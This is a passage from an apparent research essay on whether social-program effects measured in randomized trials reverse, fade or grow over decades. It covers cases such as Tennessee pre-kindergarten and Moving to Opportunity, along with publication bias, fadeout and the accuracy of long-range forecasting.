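The two groups may also have differed from the start. Welsh and colleagues cite criminologist Denise Gottfredson's calculation that the controls had a small advantage on 19 of 20 characteristics before the program began. Fathers were absent from the homes of 78 treated boys and 58 controls. But the organizers decided which pairs to keep in 1942 partly by how well boys cooperated with their counselors. Only treated boys had counselors, so this should have made the treated group look better.

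Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, then checked the finding on early death 72 years after the program. They found no significant difference in how long the men lived and concluded that the earlier harm had not persisted, which is a little stronger than their data support. Treated men died at a rate about 18 percent higher than controls of the same age, with a plausible range from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The share of men who had died by 2017 is even less informative, because 88 percent of the sample was dead by then and both groups will eventually reach 100 percent. The harm McCord found in middle age may have been real, but the study doesn't establish it beyond doubt. Welsh's team is now tracing the men's criminal records over their whole lives.

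Tennessee's free pre-kindergarten program for four-year-olds from low-income families is a clearer case of a reversal. Where sites had more applicants than places, a lottery decided who got an offer. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior*, followed 2,990 children who applied to 79 of these oversubscribed sites for the 2009 and 2010 school years. At the end of the program year, children who had attended were ahead of the control children, especially in literacy, but most of the lead disappeared by the end of kindergarten. In third grade they scored lower than the control children on state tests, with significant gaps in mathematics and science, and by sixth grade they were significantly behind in reading as well. The economist Emily Oster puts the loss at 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The children who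 attended also had more disciplinary infractions, but they were no more likely to have repeated a grade.

The early gains came from a subsample of 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to extra testing, and the later results from all 2,990. Only 24 percent of parents agreed in the first year, but comparing different families probably doesn't explain the apparent reversal, since Durkin and colleagues found similar losses in sixth grade when they looked only at the subsample.

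Missing data are a larger problem for the special education result than for the test scores. In sixth grade, 11.7 percent of children who had attended were receiving special education, compared with 8.4 percent of those who hadn't, but the state had no records for about 10 percent of the sample. If the missing attenders resembled the other attenders, about 42 percent of the missing control children would have to be in special education for the gap to disappear, which seems unlikely. Still, when Durkin and colleagues filled in the missing values statistically, the gap shrank and was no longer significant, while the losses on achievement tests hardly changed.

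It is also unclear whether more special education counts as a harm. Most of the classrooms were in elementary schools, which gave staff an extra year to notice children who needed help. *Special Education Outcomes for Students Attending a State-Funded Pre-K Program* (2026), a paper on the same trial, points out that early studies found public pre-kindergarten reduced the need for such services, while recent studies of large programs have found mixed results.

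Durkin and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they later issued a correction because they had coded the treatment variable backwards in the models behind two supplementary tables. The main results used a different model, and other researchers who reanalyzed the data through third grade with another method got similar results.

Nobody has established why the program did harm, as Steven Barnett, who directs a research institute on early education, conceded in Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*. Dale Farran, one of the researchers, told Heubeck and Vilcarino (2026), in *Does Pre-K Give Kids a Lasting Edge?*, that strict teacher control and an emphasis on letters and numbers might harm children in the long run. Others blame the elementary schools. The children who had attended pre-kindergarten didn't go on to worse schools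 than the controls, but the 12 percent who had both good schools and good teachers afterwards did better in third grade than similar controls. In 2016 the state passed a law to raise the program's quality, so the sixth-grade results come from an earlier version of the program.

The published Tennessee results also stop at about age 12. Vanderbilt University's project page says that researchers are following the children through high school. The Institute of Education Sciences grant for that work ended in June 2025, and the Institute lists the sixth-grade paper as the project's only selected publication. The team has not yet reported on graduation, so the trial has a positive result at age five, a negative one at twelve and none yet for adulthood.

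In a newer study, Heubeck and Vilcarino report that among roughly 30,000 mostly poor children in Miami, those who went to public school pre-kindergarten did better in third grade than those who went to childcare centers or to a provider's home. This does not quite contradict the Tennessee result. Parents in Miami chose the arrangement, so the groups may have differed from the start. The alternatives to pre-kindergarten also differed. In Tennessee, 63 percent of the control children whose parents gave interviews had stayed at home with a parent, relative or other caregiver. Pre-kindergarten could be better than paid childcare and worse than home care.

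The Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment tested a negative income tax, which pays households less as their own income rises (Equitable Growth, *What are the effects of cash transfers on U.S. workers across generations?*). About 4,800 families took part in the 1970s, and the treated ones received thousands of dollars a year for three or five years. Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, found the participants in government records four decades later. After the payments stopped, treated adults earned an average of $1,800 a year less than the controls. They were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, though not significantly more likely to receive them.

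Whether this counts as harm depends on why the treated adults earned less. In *Essays on the economics of inequality*, a Stanford dissertation that contains the same analysis, most of the loss falls between ages 50 and 60, which suggests that they retired earlier. A person who can afford to retire at 57 may be better off with lower earnings. The lower earnings would be a harm if poor health forced people out of work or if a few years of payments had weakened their careers. There was no clear effect on their children. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, Price and Song say they can rule out a large fall in the children's earnings, but they found no significant gain.

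Price and Song are still working on the study. They had consistent earnings records for only nine months before the payments began, according to their *Online Appendix for “The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance”* (2025). The organizers gave families with different incomes different chances of treatment, so the analysis has to adjust for earlier income, and nine months of records is a noisy measure of it.

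### Benefits that appeared in adulthood

Moving to Opportunity allocated housing vouchers by lottery among 4,604 poor families in five American cities between 1994 and 1998. One group could use the vouchers only in neighborhoods with poverty rates below 10 percent. Early evaluations found that parents offered vouchers earned no more than parents who were not, and that their children's test scores were no better. Many people concluded that neighborhoods mattered less for economic success than they had thought.

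In 2016 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz published results from tax records, which let them study participants without finding and interviewing them. Children who were under 13 when their families entered the lottery earned about $1,600 a year more than the controls in their mid-twenties if their families had been offered a restricted voucher. For those whose families used the voucher to move, the gain was about 31 percent. Older children with the same offer earned about $970 a year less than the controls, a difference that chance could explain.

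Splitting a sample by age can easily turn up a group that did well by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result in Chetty, Hendren and Katz, because the gain shrank steadily with a child's age at the time of the move, as expected if each year in a better neighborhood helps. Chetty and Hendren found the same pattern among millions of families who had moved without vouchers. But if the estimates for younger and older children are both right, the average effect would be negative with more than about 63 percent of the children aged 13 or older.

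Boston's public preschools also affected test scores and later outcomes differently. The economists Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters studied more than 4,000 children who entered admission lotteries between 1997 and 2003. Attending preschool had no detectable effect on state test scores, but it raised on-time college enrollment by 8 percentage points and high school graduation by about 6 points, and it reduced the share of children who spent time in juvenile detention.

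Durkin and colleagues describe another lottery study of Boston preschools, by Christina Weiland and colleagues, which found no effect on third-grade tests, repeated grades or special education. It followed later groups of children, so it isn't an early result from the same experiment. Its main comparison was weak because it was mostly between one preschool and another. Of the children who lost the lottery for their first choice, 72 percent went to another Boston pre-kindergarten program and 24 percent to some other preschool.

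Using test scores as a surrogate, a short-run stand-in for a long-run outcome, would have missed the later benefits in both Boston and Moving to Opportunity. If preschool can raise graduation rates without raising test scores, it could perhaps do so in Tennessee too, although scores fell there and were flat in Boston. Preschool also led to better disciplinary records in Boston but worse ones in Tennessee, which makes a late recovery in Tennessee less likely.

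### Deworming and Head Start

In the late 1990s, a charity gave deworming pills to children at 75 primary schools in western Kenya, starting in some schools two or three years before others. The economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported that the pills cut absence from school by about a quarter but did not improve test scores. Other researchers reanalyzed the data in 2015, found coding errors, and thought the evidence on attendance was weaker than the original paper had claimed.

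Joan Hamory and colleagues reported in 2021 on about 7,500 of the pupils, 20 years after the program began. Those from schools that started early, who had received two to three more years of treatment, spent 14 percent more on consumption and earned 13 percent more per hour than the others. The researchers worked hard to find people who had moved away, including those who had left Kenya. But the estimates are imprecise, and schools joined the program in an order based on an alphabetical list, which is close to random but isn't a true lottery. The size of the gain surprised many readers, since reviews of deworming trials had found little average effect on children's health or schooling. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has counted less than a fifth of the estimated effect in its own calculations, though it still treats the effect as a benefit.

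The evidence on Head Start is harder to interpret. The national randomized trial found early gains in language and literacy that soon faded, and the studies that reach adulthood are not randomized. They compare siblings, one of whom attended and one of whom did not. According to Durkin and colleagues, David Deming found in 2009 that, among siblings born between 1976 and 1986, those who had attended did better as adults, even though their lead in test scores had faded. A 2020 study by Remy Pages and colleagues followed the same people for longer and found that the advantage had shrunk. Among siblings born later, the effects were mostly negative, and those who had attended were less likely to be working or studying.

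Comparing siblings removes the differences between families, but not the reasons why a family sent only one child to Head Start. A family may be poor enough to qualify when one child is four and earn too much when the next one is. The child who attended was then also poorer in those years, which makes the program look worse than it was. Parents might instead have sent the child they thought would gain most, which would bias the comparison the other way. The change between generations could also have other explanations, including better alternatives to Head Start. Any of these may explain why the estimated effect changed sign between two sets of siblings, so the change is weaker evidence of a reversal than the Tennessee trial.

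### Which trials researchers follow

*Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics*, by Bouguen, Huang and colleagues, surveyed trials in poor countries and found that researchers had evaluated relatively few of them over the long run. Several of those had large positive effects. Tennessee's trial was one of only two large randomized trials of a public preschool program in the United States, according to Straight Talk on Evidence's *Large randomized trial finds state pre-k program has adverse effects* (2018).

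Some evaluation designs make a long follow-up impossible. Studies of state pre-kindergarten programs usually rely on the birthday cutoff for admission, comparing children who have just finished the program with slightly younger children who are about to begin it. Durkin and colleagues note that such studies almost always find benefits at the start of kindergarten. A year later the younger children have attended too, so no untreated group remains. Tennessee's program would have looked like a success if it had been evaluated only in this way, and a separate study with this design ranked its early gains among the best of any state's.

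Where a follow-up is possible, funders and researchers tend to favor trials with promising early results, which can make long-run harm look rarer than it is. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 trials find an early benefit and 700 find none, and that the long-run effect is harmful in 10 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. The true rate of long-run harm is then 17 percent. If researchers follow up 20 percent of the first group but only 2 percent of the second, they will study 74 trials and find harm in about 12 percent of them.

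Selective publication can push the figure back up. If researchers publish 90 percent of the follow-ups that find harm, because harm makes news, and half of the rest, harm will appear in about 20 percent of published follow-ups. Under other assumptions, either bias could be larger. The large benefits that Bouguen and colleagues found among development trials are as newsworthy as harms, and publishing such results more often would lower the rate again.

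Which trials get long-term follow-ups also depends on how easily participants can be traced. Joan McCord could trace nearly all the men in her study partly because most still lived in Massachusetts and because she had kept careful records since 1956. Programs that cause people to move, or that serve people who move often, are harder to follow up and may have different effects.

### The cases by early and late sign

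The table leaves out the disputes over each estimate, and "0" means no significant difference.

| Program | Early sign and outcome | Late sign and outcome | Time to late result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge-Somerville | 0 (crime) | − (repeat crime, health, work) | 30 years |
| Tennessee pre-kindergarten | + (early literacy and math) | − (test scores, discipline) | 7 years |
| Seattle-Denver payments | + (income) | − (earnings) | 40 years |
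| Moving to Opportunity, children under 13 | 0 (test scores) | + (earnings) | 14 to 18 years |
| Boston preschool | 0 (test scores) | + (high school, college) | about 14 years |
| Kenyan deworming | + (school attendance) | + (consumption, hourly pay) | 20 years |
| Head Start, born 1976–86 (siblings) | + (test scores) | + (adult outcomes) | 20 years or more |
| Head Start, later children (siblings) | + (early skills, in the randomized trial) | − (work and study) | early adulthood |

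Three of the six randomized programs had negative estimated effects at the late follow-up, but we can't infer from this that half of all programs backfire, because these trials were chosen for being famous, and several are famous because their late results were surprising. Even if the six had been drawn at random, the plausible range for the true rate would be 12 to 88 percent. The table also has no program that helped at first and later had no effect, although such fadeout is common, and none that had no effect at either point.

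The three negative signs mean different things. Only Tennessee is a strict reversal, in which a measured benefit was followed by a measured harm on similar outcomes. In Cambridge-Somerville the early result was neutral, so the later harm contradicts what Cabot expected but not what the first evaluators measured. In Seattle and Denver the early and late signs are for different outcomes, and people who wanted to give poor families more freedom to stop working might count the late result as a success. The table's two changes from zero to positive are not sign errors, because the designers had expected a benefit.

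### What a proper estimate would need

To estimate a rate, a researcher would start from a complete list of trials drawn up before the long-run results were known. Welsh and Rocque had such a list for crime prevention programs, but most of their follow-ups lasted a year or less. A trial registry, where researchers record a study before they run it, can supply the list, and the researcher would need to follow only a random sample of its trials. If 2 of 20 sampled trials had reversed, the plausible range for the rate would be about 1 to 32 percent. With 20 of 200, it would be 6 to 15 percent.

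She would also have to fix the outcomes, their weights and the follow-up date in advance. Otherwise the researchers on each trial could choose among earnings, health, crime and schooling after seeing the data, and make the effect of a program like Seattle-Denver look positive or negative as they preferred. Each record should also include what the designers expected, since hindsight would distort any later account of their expectations.

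The follow-ups would have to be large. The Cambridge-Somerville sample, which Welsh and colleagues consider more than adequate, may be large enough to detect a big effect, but its two groups of 253 have only about a 20 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. An 80 percent chance would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. Small trials could still contribute if a researcher estimated the spread of true effects across all of them, with sampling error removed, as van Zwet and colleagues did for medical trials.

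If researchers can't find a trial's participants, its long-term result would stay unknown, which widens the range of possible rates. Bouguen and colleagues think researchers could realistically evaluate a meaningful subset of existing development trials over the long run, with better tracking, government records, satellite images and mobile phone data. But the American Economic Association opened its trial registry only in 2013, so the first 20-year results from trials registered when they began would arrive in the 2030s. To get an answer sooner, researchers could sample from older lists, such as all the trials one government agency funded in the 1980s and 1990s, where the agency kept the participants' names.

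## Effects that shrink across studies and over time

Benefits disappear more often than they turn into harm. Researchers describe two kinds of shrinkage. The decline effect occurs when successive studies of the same treatment, each with new participants, report smaller and smaller effects. For example, a tutoring program's first trial might report a gain of 0.5 SD and its second a gain of 0.2 SD, both measured on the last day of tutoring. Fadeout occurs when the gap between the treated and untreated people in one study narrows over time, as when pupils who were 0.2 SD ahead on the last day of tutoring are only 0.1 SD ahead a year later.

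When a benefit has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.1, the reason it fell determines whether it is reasonable to expect it to keep falling and turn negative.

### Why later studies find smaller effects

Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.2 SD, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. Their estimates have a standard error of 0.2, and about 17 percent of the teams find a significant benefit. If journals publish only those results, the first published effect will average 0.50 SD, two and a half times the true one. A second team that repeats the study and reports whatever it finds will get 0.2 on average. The estimate shrinks even though the treatment works equally well both times, because journals selected the first result for being large, and large estimates tend to reflect good luck as well as a real effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The second team also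 has a 16 percent chance of a negative estimate, which would make the decline look like a reversal.

Publication bias can make published effects shrink over time even if journals stay just as selective. If later teams test 400 people in each group, much smaller estimates are significant, and the average published effect falls from 0.50 SD to 0.22 SD only because the studies grew. Journals may also become less selective, since a failure to find an effect is more interesting once the effect is famous. In the SCORE project, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

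Sometimes the effect itself changes, or even reverses, as Vivalt's comparisons of development programs suggested. A later study may reach different people, rely on busier staff, or recruit participants who have already heard of the finding.

### A test of the decline effect and its retraction

The psychologist Jonathan Schooler became interested in the decline effect partly because his own findings had shrunk. In 2011 he wrote that regression to the mean might explain it, but that nobody could check without access to unpublished studies. He proposed a public database in which scientists would record their hypotheses before an experiment and their results afterwards. He also pointed out that regression to the mean doesn't explain why declines are typically linear. On its own, it predicts only one drop, after the first study, though a steady increase in sample sizes could produce a longer decline.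 Schooler also thought it unlikely but not inconceivable that observing an effect could weaken it.

Schooler's best-known finding is that describing a face makes people worse at recognizing it later. When a journal organized a replication in many laboratories, Schooler (2014) called it a win–win, because success would support his finding and failure would support the decline effect. The laboratories found a smaller effect in the same direction. Regression to the mean fits that result as well as any stranger explanation does, and if every failure to replicate counts in favor of the decline effect, no replication can refute it.

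Laboratories at four universities spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings, according to UC Santa Barbara. They used large samples and preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and analyses in advance. In 2023 John Protzko, Schooler and their colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86 percent of the replications had succeeded, and they credited the rigorous methods. *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) describes critics' objection that the study could not support this causal claim because it had no comparison group of similar findings tested less carefully.

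In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the critics Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer showed that the project was originally planned to test whether merely investigating an effect makes it shrink. The researchers found no support for this and put most of those results in a supplement. The published paper was about replicability instead, and it wrongly said that the team had preregistered that analysis. It also used an unusual measure of success. Jessica (2023) explains in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* that the measure counted any replication that was significant in the predicted direction, whether or not it agreed with the earlier confirmation study, and included replications by the laboratory that had made the discovery.

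The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, citing misstated hypotheses, the missing preregistration, measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, wrote in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that the paper was inconsistent about which effects counted as the original discoveries, sometimes using those from small pilot studies and sometimes those from the later confirmation studies. She found preregistrations for only a handful of the pilots.

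The retraction removes the evidence that rigorous methods produce an 86 percent replication rate, but it doesn't show that those methods fail to help, so it isn't a reversal. The original result, that effects did not shrink merely because researchers kept studying them, came from a preregistered analysis and is more reliable. It supports selection and luck as the explanations for shrinking effects, since large planned studies leave less room for both. But 16 findings are a small sample, and the pilots, where most of the selection would have happened, were poorly documented.

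### Nudges in journals and in government

Nudges are small changes in how officials or companies present a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that leave people's options and financial incentives largely unchanged. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 eligible trials, covering 23 million people, run by two American government "nudge units". On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

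The gap is a decline effect only in a loose sense, because these are not successive studies of identical nudges. The comparison is still useful, since the nudge units kept records of every trial. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos reported that the typical nudge reached 484 people in the journals and 10,006 in government. They estimated that researchers and journals were only about a tenth as likely to publish a trial without a significant result as one with. They concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap. In the 2022 version, they attribute about 70 percent of it to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often worked face to face, while governments mostly sent letters and emails.

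The working paper also gives the signs.

| Result | Journals (74 nudges) | Government (243 nudges) |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly positive | 54% | 48% |
| Positive, not significant | 38% | 33% |
| Negative, not significant | 8% | 14% |
| Significantly negative | 0% | 6% |

The average effect stayed positive but fell to a sixth of its size, and the share of negative estimates rose from 8 to 20 percent. A few of the negative effects are probably real. If none of the 243 government nudges had any effect, about 6 would be significantly negative by chance, but 14 were. Several nudges often shared a control group, though, so one control group that did unusually well by chance could account for more than one of the 14. One website redesign meant to encourage applications to a city board had a negative effect.

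A model in the working paper sorts the government nudges into three groups. About 60 percent belong to a group with an average effect of only 0.2 points, and the rest have larger and more varied effects. The model implies that about 21 percent of the nudges truly lowered the behavior they were meant to raise, but only about 5 percent lowered it by more than half a point. A single bell curve fitted to the same trials implies 35 percent instead of 21, but DellaVigna and Linos consider that curve too restrictive.

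### How quickly effects fade in the same people

In evaluations of 67 high-quality early education programs, published between 1960 and 2007, the average effect on cognitive skills was 0.23 SD when the programs ended and then fell by a roughly constant proportion as time passed. *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, a larger review by Hart, Bailey and colleagues, pooled 86 randomized trials with 56,662 participants from infancy to adolescence. Effects on social and emotional skills persisted as well as effects on cognitive skills 6 to 12 months after the programs ended and, if anything, less well after one to two years, when both had faded further. Many people had hoped the social and emotional effects would last longer. The programs with the largest early effects faded most.

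Researchers usually measure persistence by plotting each trial's effect at follow-up against its effect at the end of the program and taking the slope of the line. A slope of 0.5 means that an extra 0.1 SD at the end of the program goes with an extra 0.05 SD at follow-up. Gilbert and Himmelsbach (2026), in *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think*, argue that this slope is usually too high because both effects are measured on the same children. If chance puts more able children in the treated group, that group will be ahead at both points, and some of its chance lead will look like a lasting benefit.

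When both estimates are equally precise, their formula for the measured slope in a large set of trials reduces to a weighted average:

measured slope = w × true persistence + (1 − w) × correlation

Here w is the share of the variation in end-of-program estimates that comes from real differences between programs. The correlation is between children's scores on the two dates. Suppose the true effects have a spread of 0.25 SD and each trial has 50 children per group, which makes w 61 percent. If the correlation is 0.5 and the benefits vanish, the measured slope will still be about 0.20. If half of each benefit persists, the slope will be 0.50, which is correct. The method therefore overstates persistence only when the correlation is higher than the true persistence. Gilbert and Himmelsbach think the correlation usually is higher, and cite an analysis of 97 outcomes in which it averaged 0.51.

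Shared luck also makes the early and late estimates more likely to have the same sign. If a program has no effect at either date and the correlation between the estimates is 0.5, their signs will match two thirds of the time. A researcher who counts sign changes within trials will therefore find fewer than if the early and late results came from separate groups of children.

The gap between two groups can close because the untreated people catch up or because the treated people fall back. In 2008 the Ugandan government gave cash grants to groups of young people who wanted to start skilled trades. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez compared them with similar groups that had applied without success, and found that the recipients were earning considerably more after four years. In 2020 they reported that after nine years the others had caught up in earnings, although the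 recipients still owned more assets. The total effect on the recipients' earnings remained positive because they had earned more for several years.

Effects may instead fade because treated children fall back. Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* describes how Protzko tested this in 2015 by looking separately at the treated and control groups in trials that had raised children's IQ. He found that the treated children lost their advantage and the control children did not catch up. IQ scores compare children with others of the same age, so a child whose score falls has progressed more slowly than they have, but hasn't necessarily forgotten anything.

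Better schooling afterwards may not help an intervention's effects last. *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of a preschool mathematics curriculum faded faster at sites where pupils learned more in the following year. Good teaching may have helped the control children catch up. If so, the faster fadeout left no children worse off.

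Fadeout also happens outside education. A trial reviewed by Straight Talk on Evidence enrolled 308 former prisoners with a history of opioid dependence and offered one group 24 weeks of naltrexone, a drug used to prevent relapse into opioid use. The treated group tested free of opioids much more often at first, but the two groups were level by the end of the 78-week follow-up.

### When a fading benefit becomes a net loss

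A benefit that fades toward zero, for example by halving each year, doesn't become a harm. So fadeout can't explain the negative effects on test scores in Tennessee's pre-kindergarten trial, where something must have slowed the treated children's learning or helped the control children more. But a program can still do net harm as its benefit fades, if it also has costs or side effects that last and outweigh what is left of it.

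Suppose a program gives 10 units of benefit in its first year, the benefit halves every year after that, and a side effect does 1 unit of harm every year. The total benefit approaches 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 units.

| Year | Benefit that year | Net effect that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +9 | +9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | +0.25 | +14.75 |
| 5 | 0.63 | −0.38 | +14.4 |
| 10 | 0.02 | −0.98 | +10 |
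| 20 | almost 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 30 | almost 0 | −1 | −10 |

The yearly effect turns negative in year 5 and the total after about year 20, although the benefit itself stays positive. The number of years before the total turns negative is roughly the first year's benefit divided by the product of the yearly cost and the share of the benefit lost each year. Overestimating how much of the benefit persists makes the predicted date too late. If 70 percent of the benefit survived each year, the total would turn negative after about 33 years, and if 30 percent survived, after about 14.

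A one-time cost can also make the sign of the net effect depend on persistence. If the same program cost 15 units at the start and had no later side effects, it would do 5 units of net good with 50 percent persistence and about 0.7 units of net harm with 30 percent. An evaluator who measured effects only on the last day of the program could not tell these two cases apart.

The weak point in the yearly example is the assumption that the side effect lasts forever while the benefit fades. If the side effect also halved every year, it would do 2 units of harm in total and the program would remain beneficial. Even with a permanent side effect, the running total never becomes negative at a discount rate above about 5.6 percent a year. Anyone arguing that a program will turn harmful therefore has to identify a harm that outlasts the benefit, such as a criminal record, a debt or an injury.

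Follow-ups of children's programs show little sign of hidden lasting harm to the skills that researchers measured. In Hart and colleagues' 86 trials, later effects were on average slightly larger than the early effects predicted, whereas such harm would have made them smaller. Harms to health, family life or behavior outside school could still have gone undetected.

### Benefits in adulthood after test scores fade

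Some programs have benefited participants as adults even though their early effects faded, which suggests that the early measurements missed part of the effect. Besides the Boston preschools, the best-known example comes from a school experiment that randomly assigned children to classrooms. Better classrooms raised the children's test scores only briefly but benefited them as adults.

Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, examined 29 interventions that had measured both children's skills and adult outcomes. The effects on skills faded considerably within two years, but the average effect on adult outcomes was about 0.04 SD. They estimate that 95 percent of similar programs would have adult effects between 0.00 and 0.09 SD, so about 1 in 40 would leave participants worse off.

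That is far below the 21 percent of education programs estimated from a bell curve to have lowered test scores, but the two figures cover different sets of programs. Hart and colleagues suggest that researchers may need optimistic expectations to raise the money for a follow-up into adulthood. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and they did not preregister the analysis. The average also combines several adult outcomes, so a gain in one may hide a loss in another.

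A small benefit may have lasted throughout rather than disappearing and coming back, since the adult effects were about as large as the effects on skills that remained after fadeout. A trial would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 SD, so most trials would report no significant difference. The early programs could also have improved something that tests don't measure, such as persistence or behavior. Hart and colleagues add that some famous late benefits come from small, old studies and might not replicate.

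Under either explanation, early results predict effects a year later better than effects in adulthood. Watts and colleagues found that the effect at the end of the mathematics program strongly predicted the effect a year later. Across Hart and colleagues' 29 interventions, larger early gains were associated with larger adult benefits, but not very strongly. In a 2018 review of school choice programs that they cite, short-term effects appeared unrelated to long-term ones.

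## Accuracy of long-range forecasts and the coin-flip question

Most decisions can't wait twenty years for a follow-up, so the people who make them have to forecast. Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. If they keep getting worse until they are no better than chance, the sign-error rate for effects in the distant future will approach 50 percent, whatever the record of past programs. Greaves reached a similar conclusion by argument alone. Testing it with data requires knowing how fast forecasts of effects lose accuracy, which most research on long-range forecasting hasn't measured.

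### States and effects

A forecast can predict a state of the world, such as average income in Kenya in 2040, or the effect of an action, such as how much a particular program will raise that income. The economist David Rhys Bernard drew this distinction in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding website Manifund. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. He pointed out that most research covers states, although people trying to improve the world need to know about effects.

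When a forecaster compares a country's future with and without a program, errors common to both forecasts cancel. Suppose her forecasts of the country's income are typically off by 10 units, and the program truly adds 1 unit. If the errors in her two forecasts have a correlation of 0.99, the error in the difference is about 1.4 units, and she will get the sign of the effect right about 76 percent of the time. If the correlation is 0.9, the error in the difference is about 4.5 units, and she will get the sign right only about 59 percent of the time. A forecaster who understands how a program works can therefore predict its effect well even if she predicts the country's income poorly, but skill at predicting income alone may leave her little better than chance at predicting the effect.

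### Forecasts that have had decades to come true

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000 could mean a universal vaccine or merely wide use of several ordinary ones. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Sources differ on what a city is, and few have figures for that exact year.

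Even the forecasts Muehlhauser could check usually had no probabilities attached. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if she gave each a 50 percent chance, but overconfident if she gave each 90 percent. Researchers seldom compared forecasts with a simple rule such as extending the existing trend, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters had little reason to try hard when nobody planned to check their predictions, and few studies could show which methods improved accuracy. Muehlhauser was also unsure how closely any of these exercises resembled the forecasts a grantmaker needs. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it had several of the same problems.

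The psychologist Philip Tetlock's projects avoided many of these faults and later produced some results over decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group did the same for changes in national borders.

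The table gives their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The "known frequency" rows give the score a forecaster would have got by assigning every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event later happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

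| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: known frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: known frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with time, but the forecasts were still better after 25 years than predictions based on the known frequency. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, measured how well forecasters separated countries where an event happened from those where it didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, scores on nuclear weapons fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for the others. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

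These results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they don't give a general rate at which accuracy declines. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute the success to easy questions in a calm period of history. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. The specialists also gave Iran an average 52 percent chance of getting the bomb within 25 years. The forecasters' ranking also depends on luck, because the specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the others did and would have scored worse if one had broken out.

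The questions were also all about states of affairs. In a commentary on the study, the political scientist Paul Poast objected that policymakers need to know what would raise or lower a risk. Two experts could agree that Iran has a 30 percent chance of going nuclear and still disagree about whether tougher sanctions would increase or reduce it. Even a perfect record of forecasting whether countries go nuclear wouldn't settle that disagreement, which is about the sign of an effect. Tetlock and colleagues give a historical example. John Maynard Keynes famously foresaw German resentment of the Treaty of Versailles, but many of the treaty's critics may well have gone on to support appeasing Hitler.

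### Forecasts of what trials will find

Bernard studied forecasts of effects using seven randomized trials that had run for at least five years. When he began, only early results were available, typically from about two years into a trial, but later results were due within months. He could therefore check a forecast of a ten-year result, in effect an eight-year forecast, without waiting eight years. He and his collaborators collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, including academics, experienced forecasters and members of the public.

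Academics and experienced forecasters did better than the public. Experienced forecasters also beat academics on a score that accounts for the whole range of effects a person considers likely, but the accuracy of the two groups' single best guesses didn't differ significantly. Everybody was overconfident, experienced forecasters least so. Neither experienced forecasters nor academics consistently beat simple benchmarks. Giving randomly chosen participants forecasting advice or details of the program or place didn't detectably help. Bernard reported on Manifund that he had fallen short of his target of 30 experienced forecasters, so the comparison between them and the academics relies on a small group.

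*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the result to help argue for trusting superforecasters over specialists about biological catastrophes in the next century, though it concedes that forecasting the impact of development programs after several years is "a far cry" from that.

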